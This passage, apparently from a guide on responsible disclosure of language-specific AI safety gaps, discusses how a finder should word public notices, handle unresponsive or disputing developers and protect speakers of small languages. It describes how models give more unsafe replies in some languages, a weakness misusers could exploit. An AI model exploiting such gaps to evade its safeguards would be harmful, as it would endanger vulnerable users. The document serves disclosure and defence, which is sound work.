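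For a chatbot that searches the web, the notice may also need to specify whether the gap depends on the language of the request, the web page or the answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) varied these three separately. Requiring four closed models to answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly because of Chinese and Hindi. Translating only the page made no consistent difference in the eight models compared. In a case like this, a warning about reading pages in Hindi would miss the problem, which comes from answering in Hindi.

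The exact version matters because models with similar names can behave differently. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, adding the other languages lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.12 but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.03. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores with and without them. A warning about "Gemini" or "AI chatbots" would be wrong for many readers. Many users don't know which version they have, so the notice should also explain where to find it, or name the app.

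A description of the type of harm should include how the model fails. Nawal and colleagues found that an answer labelled "non-harmful" could be a real refusal, an excuse about language difficulties or an unusable reply. A speaker needs different advice for each kind of failure. If the model gives dangerous advice, she shouldn't rely on it even when it sounds confident. If it refuses or produces nonsense, she needs to know that asking again probably won't work and that someone else can help.

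The range around a figure shows readers how uncertain it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an unsafe rate of 24% for one set of prompts in Yoruba, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. A machine labelled six of the 25 answers unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. The author warns against relying on any single percentage in the study. A notice based on a test this small should say that unsafe answers occur "more often" and leave out the number until someone has run a larger test.

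The retest date keeps an old warning from circulating indefinitely. If the finder can't promise a retest, she should give a date after which readers should no longer rely on the notice. Otherwise, people may avoid a model that has become safe, or assume it must have improved by now.

The notice should appear in X first, and a second speaker should check the translation. If many speakers don't read X comfortably, a recording that people can share by phone will reach more of them. Clinics and journalists can follow a link to a longer version with the method, the rate of needless refusals and the developer's reply.

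### A developer that ignores the deadline

Piao and colleagues describe a research team that reported a weakness in several commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the providers made no fix at the time. A finder should expect the same, but she can improve her chances of a response by putting her publication date at the top of her report. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about planned publication to set priorities, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms in that survey have a question about it.

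If the developer doesn't respond about the self-harm gap, little changes. X speakers should have had their warning long before the deadline. When the deadline arrives, the finder publishes the full study without the unsafe replies, and adds the dates she contacted the developer.

If the developer doesn't answer her about the violence gap, she moves from the first row of the table to the second, where the best option is a notice that doesn't name the language. She announces that Model M has an unrepaired weakness in one language, that the developer hasn't answered, and that a named institute has the details. Large customers can then ask the developer about it. If she does nothing, the developer learns that it can ignore her deadlines, and her next report will have less effect.

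The harder question is whether she should ever name the language while the gap remains open. The forum suggests that after 12 months a specific weakness could circulate more widely, though not necessarily to the public, even if it hasn't been fixed. By then, more misusers will probably have found the gap themselves, so secrecy is less valuable. She should still ask the institute first, because it may know whether anyone is exploiting the gap. If the answers could help someone kill large numbers of people, the fact that a year has passed isn't a good enough reason to name the language.

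### A language with 5,000 speakers

Suppose 400 of the 5,000 speakers use Model M each month, and the other assumptions from the first case stay the same. Four of them raise self-harm each month, and the gap causes 0.24 extra unsafe replies a month, or between one and two over six months. A notice that leads a quarter of the users elsewhere prevents about a third of one unsafe reply over those six months.

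A rule that ranks languages by total harm will always put this one last. Yet each of the four people faces the same risk as a speaker of a language with millions of users, and warning them takes little effort. The finder should therefore use the risk per conversation to decide whether speakers deserve a warning, and total harm only to decide which language to work on first.

The finder can reach the 5,000 speakers through the clinic, the school, the local radio station and the community's council. This gives them most of the benefit of an international announcement, with less risk that the developer drops the language or that outsiders stigmatise it. She shouldn't publish the number of users who raise self-harm, because in a community this small the neighbours might guess who they are.

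Local warnings put little pressure on the developer, so the finder could also publish one result for a group of small languages, for example that the model fails the same test in nine of twelve languages with under 10,000 speakers each. In its July brief, the forum suggests something similar for testing, with full tests for high-priority languages and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. A developer could adopt such a standard for all small languages without waiting for a separate campaign on each.

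A misuse gap in this language would be different, because anyone with translation software could exploit it. The number of speakers limits how many people a warning could protect, but not how many could exploit the gap. Naming the language would therefore do almost no good and could do a lot of harm, so the finder should report the gap privately.

### A disputed measurement

Suppose the developer replies that there is no self-harm gap because the true unsafe rate is 2% in both languages. The finder can still use the decision rule if she estimates the probability that she is right.

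If the gap is real, each person who finds the safer alternative gains 0.36 units, and each person who finds nothing loses 0.52. If it isn't real, moving to the alternative gains nothing, and finding nothing costs 0.88, because Model M would have been just as good. The probability at which the notice breaks even depends on how many of those who leave find no help:

| Share who find no help | The notice is worthwhile if the gap is at least this likely to be real |
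|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 41% or more | Never |

If a good helpline exists, the finder should warn people even if she thinks the developer is probably right to dispute the result, but without one she needs to be much more certain that the result is correct. Even a developer that disputes the result could therefore do some good straight away by showing the helpline's number to everyone who raises self-harm in X.

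The notice should say that the developer disagrees. The CVE Program, which runs a public catalogue of software flaws, offers a precedent in its *CVE Record Dispute Policy*. A record can carry a "DISPUTED" tag when nobody has conclusively shown that the flaw exists, and both sides have to document their reasons. For a language gap, the finder and the developer could each publish their rates, the number of requests and who graded the answers.

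Someone independent should then try to settle the dispute. Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel, and Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of it at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention. The trial showed that such a panel can work at an organised event, where the developer has agreed to take part. Elsewhere, the finder may have to ask a university or a government institute to grade a sample without telling the graders which side it came from.

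Some disputes will be about definitions. The developer may count a confused reply as safe because it contains no dangerous advice, while the finder counts it as unsafe because it left a person in distress without help. If they count dangerous, confused and refused replies separately, they may agree on every number. The notice can then report all three numbers and let speakers decide which matter.
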